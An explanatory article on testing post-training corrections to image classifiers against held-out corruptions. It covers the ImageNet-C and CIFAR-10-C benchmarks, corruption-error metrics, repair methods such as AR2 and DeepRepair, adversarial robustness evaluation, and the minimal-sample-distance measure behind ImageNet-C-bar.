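# Testing fixes to trained models on distribution shifts they were not developed on

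## What a post-hoc correction is, and what it means to hold a shift out

A post-hoc correction is a change that developers make to a machine-learning model after training, usually to repair a weakness found in testing or use. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. They are highly accurate on clear photographs but lose much of that accuracy when the same photographs are made noisy, blurred or foggy. A developer can respond by training the model further on damaged images, replacing some of its stored numbers, or rescaling its outputs. Checking that the repair works on the damage the developer had in mind is fairly easy, but finding out whether it also works on other kinds of damage takes more care.

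Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, provide a typical case. They took ResNet-50, a widely used classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training, with Gaussian noise added to half of the photographs in each batch. Gaussian noise is an independent random change to every pixel, and looks like the grain of a picture taken in poor light. Accuracy rose from 29% to 67% on new photographs with this noise and stayed at 76.1% on clear ones. The improvement on noise did not extend to fog, where accuracy went from 46% to 45%.

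### Terms

The original ResNet-50 in this example is the base model, the trained model before any correction. Noise and fog are corruptions, which are transformations that change an image's appearance but not its correct label. For example, a photo of a dog should still be labeled "dog" after fog is added. Related corruptions form a corruption family, such as all the noises or all the blurs. Severity is the strength of a corruption, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

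Corruptions are one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it later receives. They are convenient because a tester can add fog, for example, to any labelled photograph and keep the label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst small change an attacker could find for a particular model.

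Holding a shift out means keeping it away from the correction until the final test. Development corruptions are those that developers use in any way to build, train or tune a correction, and held-out corruptions are those they use only for the final test. A corruption can be a development corruption even if developers never train on it. Rusak and colleagues, for example, did not train on fog, but they compared several strengths of noise by accuracy on a benchmark that includes fog and kept the versions with the best overall performance. Results on fog therefore had a small influence on which correction they chose, so fog was not held out in the strict sense.

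### Four kinds of correction

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, 2026) surveys methods for changing a trained model and sorts them by criteria including their mechanism, the data they need and how long the changes last. Four kinds of method are relevant to distribution shift.

Weight repair alters a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Fine-tuning is the most familiar form. *PRUNE* (2025) distinguishes it from methods that find the weights behind an error and modify them directly, and from methods that attach an extra "patch" network to the faulty one. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, alternate fine-tuning with a step that trains the network to rely on the same regions in a corrupted image as in the clean original. All of these methods risk breaking cases the model used to get right.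 *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes NeuRecover, a technique that changes only a small number of weights to reduce this risk.

A second approach leaves most of the weights alone and replaces the model's internal statistics. Many image networks contain layers that rescale signals using a mean and variance stored during training. Noise or fog in the images changes the actual mean and variance, so the stored values no longer match. A developer can recompute them from unlabelled corrupted images. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives.

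Rescaling the outputs is even simpler. In its most common form, the developer divides the classifier's final scores by a single constant before converting them into probabilities. This doesn't change the ranking of the categories, so accuracy stays the same. Only the model's confidence in its answers changes, so judging this correction requires a measure other than accuracy.

Edits to a language model target a specific fact or tendency in the text it produces. Developers change selected weights or add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. The shift to test against is then more likely to be a rephrased question or an unfamiliar context than a corrupted image.

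### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet-C is the common test bed for corrections to image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs, which gives 75 variants. They added one extra corruption per family for developers to tune on.

| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
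| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Some of the groupings are loose. Brightness, for example, counts as weather because it varies with daylight. Where possible, the program also varies a corruption between images, so each photograph gets different fog. The benchmark is still in use. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares training algorithms on the same 15 corruptions and four families.

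Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that training on ImageNet-C's test corruptions would cause researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 variants. The published version only discourages it, asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it, and permits training with other distortions such as uniform noise. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 breaks the stricter rule, because its training used the same noise strengths as the benchmark's own Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues print overall scores of this kind in brackets to mark the overlap. Researchers also differ over what the four extra corruptions are for, and *BIRD* (2025) reverses the intended split by training on the 15 main corruptions and testing on the four extra ones.

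CIFAR-10-C is a smaller companion that applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. With the extra corruptions included, it has 950,000 images (19 corruptions × 5 severities × 10,000), according to rbalestr-lab's documentation page, *CIFAR-10-C*. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) explain in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* that the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5, so anyone who loads only the start of a file tests on the mildest corruptions. The 2018 version of the ImageNet-C paper cautions that results on images this small do not predict robustness on larger ones.

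Even within ImageNet-C, results can depend on the version of the images. The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also contain slight compression effects. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this compression by applying the corruptions in memory. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scored 45% on Gaussian noise, against 29% for the one that Rusak and colleagues tested on the compressed files. The two networks were trained separately, so compression may not explain the whole difference. But the 16-point gap is larger than the gain from many corrections, so a tester should measure performance before and after a correction on the same set of images.

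### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates ignores this. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for it by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

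and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(f, c) over the 15 test corruptions. Papers usually give both as percentages, and lower is better.

Suppose a model's error rates on one corruption are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%. The sums are 200 and 250, so the model's corruption error is 200/250, or 80%. In actual results on Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and the base ResNet-50's is 70.7%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80%. Fine-tuning on noise lowers its average error to about 33% and its corruption error to 37%, but raises its corruption error on fog from 66% to 67%. The mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15 corruptions falls from 77% to 65%, so the slight decline on fog can't be seen from the mCE alone.

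Dividing by a reference also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error on brightness is only 56.5%, so removing ten points of error there lowers the corruption error by about 18, compared with about 11 for Gaussian noise. The effect can be much larger with a better reference model. Yin and colleagues used their own ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier as the reference, which gives that classifier an mCE of 100 by definition. Training a second classifier with Gaussian noise from the start raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 77% to 83%, but the mCE only fell to 98, in large part because of fog. The reference classifier's error on fog was about 10% and the noise-trained classifier's was 28%, which is a corruption error of 280. mCEs from different papers are therefore comparable only if they divide by the same model.

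### The gain, and three questions about it

For judging a correction, a plain difference is easier to read. The gain on corruption c is

G(c) = Acc(corrected, c) − Acc(base, c)

where Acc is accuracy on the same inputs, averaged over the severities. A positive gain means that the correction helped on that corruption, and a negative one that it did harm. The ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Gaussian noise gives these values, in percentage points:

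| What is new in the test | Corruption | Base | Corrected | G(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the images | Gaussian noise | 29 | 67 | +38 |
| The corruption, within the noise family | Shot noise | 27 | 65 | +38 |
| The corruption, within the noise family | Impulse noise | 24 | 64 | +40 |
| The family | JPEG compression | 53 | 60 | +7 |
| The family | Frosted glass blur | 27 | 33 | +6 |
| The family | Snow | 33 | 34 | +1 |
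| The family | Fog | 46 | 45 | −1 |

Accuracy over all 15 corruptions rose by 10 points, from 39.2% to 49.2%. The three noise corruptions account for nearly eight of those points, and the average gain on the other 12 was 2.9 points. Whether the correction works is therefore three separate questions, and a single average mixes their answers.

A correction usually works on new images with the same corruption it was fitted to, and one that doesn't has not learned even its own task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier than ResNet-50, on 10,000 blurred photographs. Its accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. The test photographs have to be new because ImageNet-C uses the same underlying photographs for every corruption.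 A developer who fits a correction to its noise files and then tests on its fog files has changed the corruption but is still testing on the photographs used for fitting.

The evidence is mixed on whether a fix developed on one corruption works on others of the same family, so a shared family is only a weak reason to expect some transfer. A fix developed on Gaussian noise carried over to shot and impulse noise almost without loss. But Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to give the same output for an image with uniform noise as for the clean image, and found no improvement even on the other noises. They also cite a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalise to other blurs.

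Corrections tuned on one family of corruptions have had mixed results on others. Gao and colleagues saw little or no change when they tested their blur-tuned models on noise and their noise-tuned models on blur. Dodge and Karam (2017) had earlier reported, in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, that a network fine-tuned on noise did well on noisy images and poorly on blurred ones. The noise-trained models of Yin and colleagues did worse on fog, dropping from 90% to 72% on CIFAR-10-C and from 57% to 47% on ImageNet-C, although these models were trained with noise from the start rather than corrected afterwards. Rusak and colleagues are more optimistic. They stress that training with noise of the right strength helps on most corruptions outside the noise family, which they call surprising given earlier failures.

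Their results also show that the choice of question can decide which correction looks better. The version above was fine-tuned on the benchmark's own noise strengths, and they fine-tuned a second with a single, stronger level of noise. On Gaussian noise, the second version reached 58%, nine points below the first. On the 12 corruptions outside the noise family, it averaged 47.1%, while the first averaged 45.2%. A developer who tested only on noise would have kept the first version, even though it does worse on average on the other corruptions.

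## Repairing a model on the same corruptions that test it

A correction overfits to a corruption when it learns the marks of that corruption instead of a general tolerance of damaged images. Testing on the same corruption can't reveal this, even with new photographs, because they carry the same marks. Yet much of the published evidence for repair methods comes from such tests.

### Networks trained on one distortion

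Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave an early and clear demonstration in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and distorted the photographs with noise, blur, reduced contrast, rotation and other changes. Volunteers in a laboratory saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They completed 82,880 trials in total.

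The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single distortion at the same strengths as in the test. Each network beat the volunteers by a large margin on its own distortion. On the other distortions, these networks did slightly better in a few cases and worse in others than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs. The worst failures involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

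Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14% on the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the task was feasible. Testing only on the eight training distortions would have suggested that the networks could cope with distortion in general.

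Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise paired with one other distortion. These networks did better than the specialised ones, including on a few distortions outside their training, but they had also trained for twice as long. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when trained for longer, so the pairing may have contributed little. It can be similarly hard to tell why a correction helps, because it usually gives the base model extra training as well as new data.

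These networks learned from distorted images from the start, so their results don't apply directly to corrections made after training. Rusak and colleagues started with a network already trained on clear photographs, and their correction carried over from Gaussian noise to impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Another difference is that Geirhos and colleagues added their uniform noise to grey images with contrast reduced to 30%. Either difference could matter, so poor transfer between types of noise is a risk to check for and not a general rule.

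The gap between networks and people has also narrowed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a later comparison of 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness, and two exceeded it on an overall measure. None came close to people on low-pass filtering, a form of blur.

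### AR2 and its 15 models

AR2, the repair method by Zhang and colleagues, is a recent example of a correction built and tested on the same corruptions. It relies on class activation maps, which are coarse heat maps of the image regions that count towards a category. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps f₁, f₂, and so on. The map for category c is their weighted sum,

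M(c) = w(c, 1) f₁ + w(c, 2) f₂ + …

where w(c, k) is the weight that connects feature map k to category c. Zhang and colleagues found that corruption moves or breaks up the highlighted regions, and that these changes go along with mistakes. The repair proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the base model, and keep the original unchanged as a reference.
2. Apply one corruption, at severity 3, to the training images.
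3. List the categories that rank highest for the clean image or for its corrupted version, taking the top three for each on CIFAR and the top five on ImageNet.
4. Adjust the copy's convolutional layers so that its maps for both versions move towards the reference model's map for the clean image.
5. Fine-tune the copy on clean and corrupted images with their correct labels.
6. Return to step 4, for 30 rounds on CIFAR and 10 on ImageNet.

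Step 4 minimises a loss with two terms for each listed category. If x is the clean image, x′ its corrupted version and R the reference model's map, the loss is

Σ over c of [ MSE(M(c, x), R(c, x)) + α · MSE(M(c, x′), R(c, x)) ]

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two maps and α sets the weight of the corrupted image. The first term discourages the copy from changing how it handles clean images. The second pulls its response to the corrupted image towards the response to the clean one.

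Zhang and colleagues run the whole procedure separately for each of the 15 corruptions, producing 15 models. They then test the fog model on fog, the snow model on snow, and so on, at all five severities. They average these 15 results to get the mCE that they compare with other methods. The main method they compare against is AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training photograph and teaches the network to answer consistently across them.

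| Benchmark | AR2 mCE | AugMix mCE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 30.4 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.7 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 54.0 | 64.1 |

The comparison between AR2 and AugMix is unequal because only AR2 trains on the corruption it will be tested on. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) lists the nine operations in its version of AugMix: automatic contrast adjustment, equalisation, posterising, solarising, rotation, shearing in two directions and shifting in two directions. None is a test corruption, although the contrast adjustments may be related to one.

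AugMix also produces a single model for all corruptions, while AR2 produces a separate model for each. No single AR2 model has an mCE of 30.4, so getting that performance in use would require identifying the corruption in each image and sending the image to the matching model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 15 models are resource-intensive, and that the need for representative corrupted data may limit the method on unseen corruptions.

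Even with these advantages, AR2 did worse than AugMix on three of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions: Gaussian noise, shot noise and defocus blur. On defocus blur, its corruption error was 71.5, compared with 63.4 for AugMix, although AR2's model had trained on that same blur.

The results on each model's own corruption show that AR2's models did more than memorise their training images, since the test photographs and four of the five severities were new. But it is unclear how much of the gain comes from aligning the maps. Fine-tuning without that step lowered the mCE on CIFAR-10-C only from 94.2 to 82.0, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that alignment is essential. Yet Rusak and colleagues, using plain fine-tuning, reached a corruption error of 37 on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, where AR2 reached 64.2. They trained on the benchmark's full range of noise strengths, while AR2 used only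 severity 3 and stored one corrupted copy of each ImageNet photograph. Plain fine-tuning may therefore have been a weaker baseline in the AR2 experiments than it needed to be.

### Reading the transfer matrix

Another part of the same paper provides better evidence about unseen corruptions. Zhang and colleagues tested each of the 15 repaired models on all 15 corruptions and recorded the change in corruption error in a transfer matrix, a table with one column for each repaired model and one row for each test corruption. Its 225 cells measure different things depending on their position.

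| Cells | Number | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | 15 | The images and most severities |
| Off the diagonal, within a family | 42 | The corruption as well |
| Off the diagonal, across families | 168 | The family as well |

The noise family has three corruptions, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 within-family cells. The blur, weather and digital families have four each, so each contributes 4 × 3 = 12. The headline mCE uses only the 15 diagonal cells, where the model is tested on the same corruption used to repair it, and leaves out the other 210.

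On CIFAR-10-C, the results in those 210 cells are encouraging. Corruption error rose in only seven of them, by at most 6.8 points, and fell by more than 20 points in many others. Six of the seven increases came from the model repaired on contrast, and the seventh came from the model repaired on fog. The digital family contains only three corruptions besides contrast, so at least three of the contrast model's six increases were on corruptions from other families.

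The results on ImageNet-C are much weaker. Corruption error rose in 72 of the 210 cells, or about a third. Between 18% and 43% of the cross-family cells got worse, depending on whether all or none of the 42 within-family cells are among those 72. The average rise was only 0.84 points, so the repairs seem to have done little damage. But the other 138 cells include those with no change as well as those with a gain, and counting them doesn't show how much the repairs helped.

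The 210 cells are also not independent trials, because they come from only 15 models. A single model can account for most of the harmful cells, as the contrast model did on CIFAR-10-C.

The matrix also allows a fairer comparison with AugMix. A tester could average one repaired model's error over the 14 corruptions not used to repair it, then compare the result with AugMix's average error over the same 14. Repeating this for all 15 models would show how well a typical AR2 repair does on corruptions it was not built for.

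### Test sets made only of failures

Some repair studies do test on other corruptions but choose the images in a way that hides harm. Yu and colleagues consider a developer who has a few images that a deployed model got wrong. Their method, DeepRepair, copies the visual style of these failures onto ordinary training images and fine-tunes the model on the result. It sorts the failures into five clusters so that a few typical examples can guide the process, and it mixes in the nine AugMix operations to avoid overfitting to one style.

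To test the method, they ran three CIFAR-10 networks on each of the 15 corruptions and collected the images each network misclassified. For each network and corruption, they used 1,000 of these failures for the repair and kept the rest for the test. One of the networks, AllConvNet, misclassified 28,218 of the 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, which left 27,218 for testing. After the repair, it classified 55% of these correctly, compared with 36% after fine-tuning with AugMix.

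The base model scores zero on such a test set because the set contains only its mistakes, so the repaired model can't score lower. In the Gaussian noise example, the repair fixed about 15,000 images, but the score would be the same if it had also made the network misclassify all 21,782 images it used to get right. For the corruption under repair, Yu and colleagues address this by also plotting accuracy on the full set of corrupted images. For other corruptions, they report accuracy only on the failure sets. They conclude from large improvements on those sets that the repair does not harm robustness to other corruptions, but this test could not have detected harm.

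The improvements do show that a DeepRepair model fixes many mistakes on corruptions that were not used in the repair. Some of this improvement may come from the AugMix operations, which are meant to help with corruption in general. Another weakness of the random split is that each photograph occurs at five severities, so the same photograph can guide the repair at one severity and appear in the test at another.

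*ArchRepair* (2021), which repairs a network block by block, also evaluates its repairs on corruptions other than the target. It reports no loss of robustness on them, and a repair built on fog improved performance on other corruptions. However, every repair method in the comparison failed when the target was shot noise in Tiny-ImageNet-C, a smaller counterpart to ImageNet-C.

### Repair, generalization and drawdown sets

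The terms usually used in the repair literature make it easy to overlook a missing held-out test. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses three sets of inputs. The repair set contains the inputs that the repair must fix, the generalization set contains other inputs similar to these, and the drawdown set contains inputs that are not similar to them. Drawdown is the accuracy that the model loses on the drawdown set.

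In one experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur, the base model recognised clear handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy but foggy ones with only about 20%. For the repair set, they took up to 100 digits and required the right answer at every degree of fog between the clear image and the foggy one. Their method separates the part of the network that decides which units are active from the part that computes the output. Changing one layer of the second part then has a linear effect on the output, so the method can use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the smallest change to that layer that meets every requirement or prove that no such change exists.

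These are the results of repairing the network's last layer with 100 digits:

| Set | Contents | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 100 digits, from clear to foggy | 20.0% at the foggy end | 100% |
| Generalization | 10,000 foggy digits | 19.5% | 65.5% |
| Drawdown | The same 10,000 digits without fog | 96.5% | 90.6% |

The guarantee covers only the repair set, and accuracy is about 34 points lower on other foggy digits. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such guarantee, but with a well-chosen learning rate it did better on both those digits and clear ones. Accuracy rose by 60 points on the foggy digits and fell by 3.2 on the clear ones. With a different learning rate, the gain was 37.7 points and the loss was 31.4.

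None of the three sets contains a new corruption. Generalization is measured on other foggy digits and drawdown on clear ones, so a repair could do well on all three sets and still make the model worse on blurred or noisy digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compare their method with a version of fine-tuning that holds out a quarter of the repair set and stops when accuracy on that quarter begins to fall. The held-out images have the same corruption as the images used for training.

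Recent definitions of a successful repair also don't require testing it on a different fault. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires only that a measure of the original fault fall below a chosen threshold and that accuracy on clean inputs drop by no more than a chosen amount. For corruptions, the tester can close this gap by comparing the base and corrected models on a fourth set, made of held-out corruptions.

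### A repair for driving sensors

Even in recent work, it can be hard to tell what was held out. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) correct systems that detect cars by combining camera images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They leave the trained detector unchanged and insert small modules that adjust each sensor's signals before the detector combines them. They test on KITTI-C, a driving benchmark with 20 corruptions at five severities. With modules for both sensors, one detector's average precision, a score out of 100, rose from 73.65 to 77.01 across the corruptions.

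Thai and colleagues trained the camera module on a mix of 12 families of image corruption at severities 1 to 3, so severities 4 and 5 were new in the test. They do not name the 12 families or give separate results for corruptions absent from training, so the overlap in corruption types between training and test is unknown. The largest gains from the camera module alone were 20 points on snow, 20 on rain and 16 on fog, which would show impressive transfer only if the training mix contained no weather.

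The overlap is clearer for the lidar module. Thai and colleagues compared four versions of one of its components on 16 of the 20 test corruptions and reported results for the version with the highest average, so those 16 are development corruptions in the strict sense. With the lidar module alone, average precision rose by about 1.2 points on the 16 and fell by about 0.6 points on the other four, which are motion blur and three kinds of camera noise.

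This contrast is not good evidence of overfitting, because the four remaining corruptions damage the camera image, which the lidar module does not repair, and the winning version beat the runner-up by only 0.08 points. But the benchmark has no unused lidar corruptions left on which to test the module.

### Repairs against deliberate attacks

Overfitting is more serious with adversarial attacks, where someone searches for a small change to an image that makes the model fail. The radius is the most that the attack may change any pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and usually finds stronger attacks. AutoAttack is even stronger because it runs several attacks.

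Testing a repaired model only against a weak attack can overstate its robustness. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) examines repairs that retrain a model on adversarial images selected by a software-testing measure. One repaired model classified 67.9% of images correctly under FGSM, a weak attack, but only 23.8% under the stronger AutoAttack.

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found a more extreme gap. They repaired networks using images attacked with PGD, then ran AutoAttack on the repaired networks at the same radius. The methods they compared included Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable method and their own, PatchPro, which adds small "patch" networks to the original. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 network repaired with 50 attacked images.

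| Test | Provable repair | PatchPro |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked images used in the repair | 100% | 100% |
| Other attacked versions of the same photographs | 69.8% | 100% |
| AutoAttack on the same photographs | 0% | 100% |
| AutoAttack on 10,000 test photographs | 0% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy lost on clean photographs | 13.6 points | 0 points |

The provable repair's guarantee held on the 50 images, and the repair also worked on most other attacked versions of the same photographs. But AutoAttack, which searches for a version that still causes a mistake, found one every time. Testing on a sample of attacked images shows how often the repair works, but not whether an attacker can find a version that defeats it.

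PatchPro's 93.4% accuracy under attack exactly matches the original network's accuracy on clean photographs, but it is evidence only about a defence that has access to the clean image. For a new photograph, PatchPro picks its patches according to the category that the original network assigns to the clean version, and it keeps the same patches for every altered version within the radius. In use, a model may receive only the altered image, which the original network may misclassify. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such images and recover the right category. Accuracy without the clean image would depend on that method.

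Average accuracy is a suitable summary for corruptions that occur by chance, but not for attacks, because an attacker will use whichever one works best. The 67.9% under FGSM and the 23.8% under AutoAttack average about 46%, but someone able to run AutoAttack could reduce the model's accuracy to 23.8%.

Even the lowest score in a list of attacks can be too optimistic. Suppose that two attacks each fool a model on 30% of images, and that they succeed on different images. Accuracy is 70% under either attack, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60% of images and leaves the model with 40%. The appropriate measure counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack in the test:

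worst-case accuracy ≤ lowest accuracy under any one attack ≤ average accuracy over attacks

The same reasoning applies to ordinary corruptions when someone can choose which one to use. A person trying to get a banned photograph past an automatic filter can try blur, noise and heavy compression in turn. A repair that improves average accuracy across all three may give no protection if one of them still works as well as before.

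## How different the held-out corruptions must be

A developer can keep every test corruption out of development and still train on something that has nearly the same effect on an image. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They also proposed a way to measure how alike two image transformations are, and used it to build a benchmark of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

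### Shifted copies that act like blur

Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images to add variety. For each classifier, they used one basic type of alteration, either a geometric change, such as shifting the image sideways, or a colour change. They altered several copies of each image and overlaid them, as AugMix does.

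All the classifiers were tested on motion blur, which none had trained on. Those trained with geometric alterations did much better than a classifier trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The geometric alterations helped because a photograph overlaid with slightly shifted copies of itself looks like one taken with a moving camera.

A rule that bans only "motion blur" from training would still allow training on something close to it. AugMix's nine operations include shifting the image in two directions, so its good results on blur may come partly from training on similar images. The same applies to DeepRepair, which mixes those operations into its repairs.

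Held-out corruptions from the same benchmark can still be too similar to those used in development. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 to serve as an independent check. *BIRD*, which trains on the 15 and tests on the four, therefore tests mostly on corruptions similar to those it trained on. *Family Matters* (2025) adapts models on ten of the 15 corruptions and tests them on the other five. Each family of corruptions has only three or four members, so any choice of five splits at least one family between adaptation and testing.

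Failure on held-out corruptions closely related to the development ones is strong evidence against a correction, even though success on them is only weak evidence for it. In *Family Matters*, two methods, one that masks fine detail during adaptation and one that masks scattered pixels, fell to near-chance accuracy on all five held-out corruptions.

### Minimal sample distance

To compare transformations, Mintun and colleagues use the internal features of an ordinary classifier, trained without any of the augmentations under study. The classifier's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, h(x). The feature vector of a transformation t is the average change it causes in those numbers:

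f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Subtracting h(x) removes most of what is specific to the photograph, and averaging over a fixed sample of photographs leaves the typical effect of the transformation. Two transformations are similar if the straight-line distance between their vectors is small, even if their programs have nothing in common.

A developer rarely uses just one transformation, though. AugMix can produce millions of different combinations, and even a single corruption varies at random from image to image. The obvious way to compare two such collections is to average the vectors in each and measure the distance between the averages:

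d_avg = ‖average f(a) − average f(c)‖

where a ranges over the training augmentations and c over random versions of the test corruption.

Comparing a held-out corruption with the average feature vector of the training augmentations fails when the augmentations are varied. For example, suppose each feature vector is a single number, with impulse noise at 0 and motion blur at 10. If a developer trains on 10% impulse noise and 90% motion blur, the average is 9, which is far from impulse noise even though a tenth of the training images contain it.

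Mintun and colleagues ran this experiment with real networks. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in the mixture, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few relevant examples were enough. They therefore replaced the average over augmentations with the closest single one:

d_min = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

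This is the minimal sample distance. In the simplified example it is 0 for any mixture that contains some impulse noise. For CIFAR-10, the calculation averaged over 100 photographs and 100 random versions of each corruption, and took the minimum over 100,000 sampled augmentations. A larger sample can only lower the minimum, so distances are comparable only between samples of the same size.

A further experiment with AugMix shows that a network can benefit from even a small number of transformations similar to the test corruptions. Training normally draws about five million different transformations, but a random set of about 1,000 gave the same error on CIFAR-10-C. When Mintun and colleagues picked about 100 transformations closest to the test corruptions, they beat ordinary AugMix, but by only about one point. Picking the most distant ones instead raised the error by about five points. A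 tester checking for overlap should therefore look at everything in the development recipe, including transformations that it applies only rarely.

### How well the distance predicts error

Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on 512 augmentation recipes, one for each possible subset of AugMix's nine operations. For every recipe, they trained a classifier, measured its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption, and calculated the minimal sample distance from the recipe to that corruption. They then compared the recipes' ranking by distance with their ranking by error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if recipes with smaller distances always have lower errors and about 0 if there is no relationship.

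The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

The 512 recipes are far from independent because they are built from the same nine operations. Solarising, which inverts the brightest pixels, greatly reduces the distance to impulse noise, and sideways shifts do the same for motion blur. A high correlation between distance and error may therefore partly reflect whether a recipe contains one such operation. But distance also tends to rise with error for three published recipes, AugMix, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian. AutoAugment uses sequences of image edits selected for accuracy on clean images, and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square area of each photograph.

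Patch Gaussian is also close to frosted glass blur by this measure, although glass blur is grouped with the blurs. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random, so its effect on the classifier is more like that of noise. If a tester developed a correction on noise and held out the whole blur family, the test would still include a corruption similar to noise.

### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If similar training material explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To check, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, and a smaller counterpart for CIFAR-10, in the following way:

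1. Write 30 new corruptions at ten severities each, based on image filters and noise generators available online. They include warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide part of the picture.
2. Sort the severities of each corruption into groups of five, with a spread of errors similar to ImageNet-C's.
3. Draw 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions, and admit only those on which an ordinarily trained classifier has an average error within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
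4. Calculate how far each candidate benchmark is from ImageNet-C.
5. Rank the 30 corruptions by their average contribution to that distance, and keep the top ten.

For step 4, they find the nearest ImageNet-C corruption to each new one and average the distances:

D = average over new corruptions c of [minimum over ImageNet-C corruptions c′ of d_avg(c, c′)]

The distance between averages is suitable here because each side is a single corruption rather than a broad mixture. Distance is measured to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, so a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from all of them.

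The difficulty matching in step 3 matters because stronger damage usually moves an image further in the feature space. Without it, the procedure would tend to pick the harshest corruptions, and a correction might do badly on them only because little of the image was left to recognise. If the corruptions are so mild that the base model makes few errors on them, even an excellent correction can gain little.

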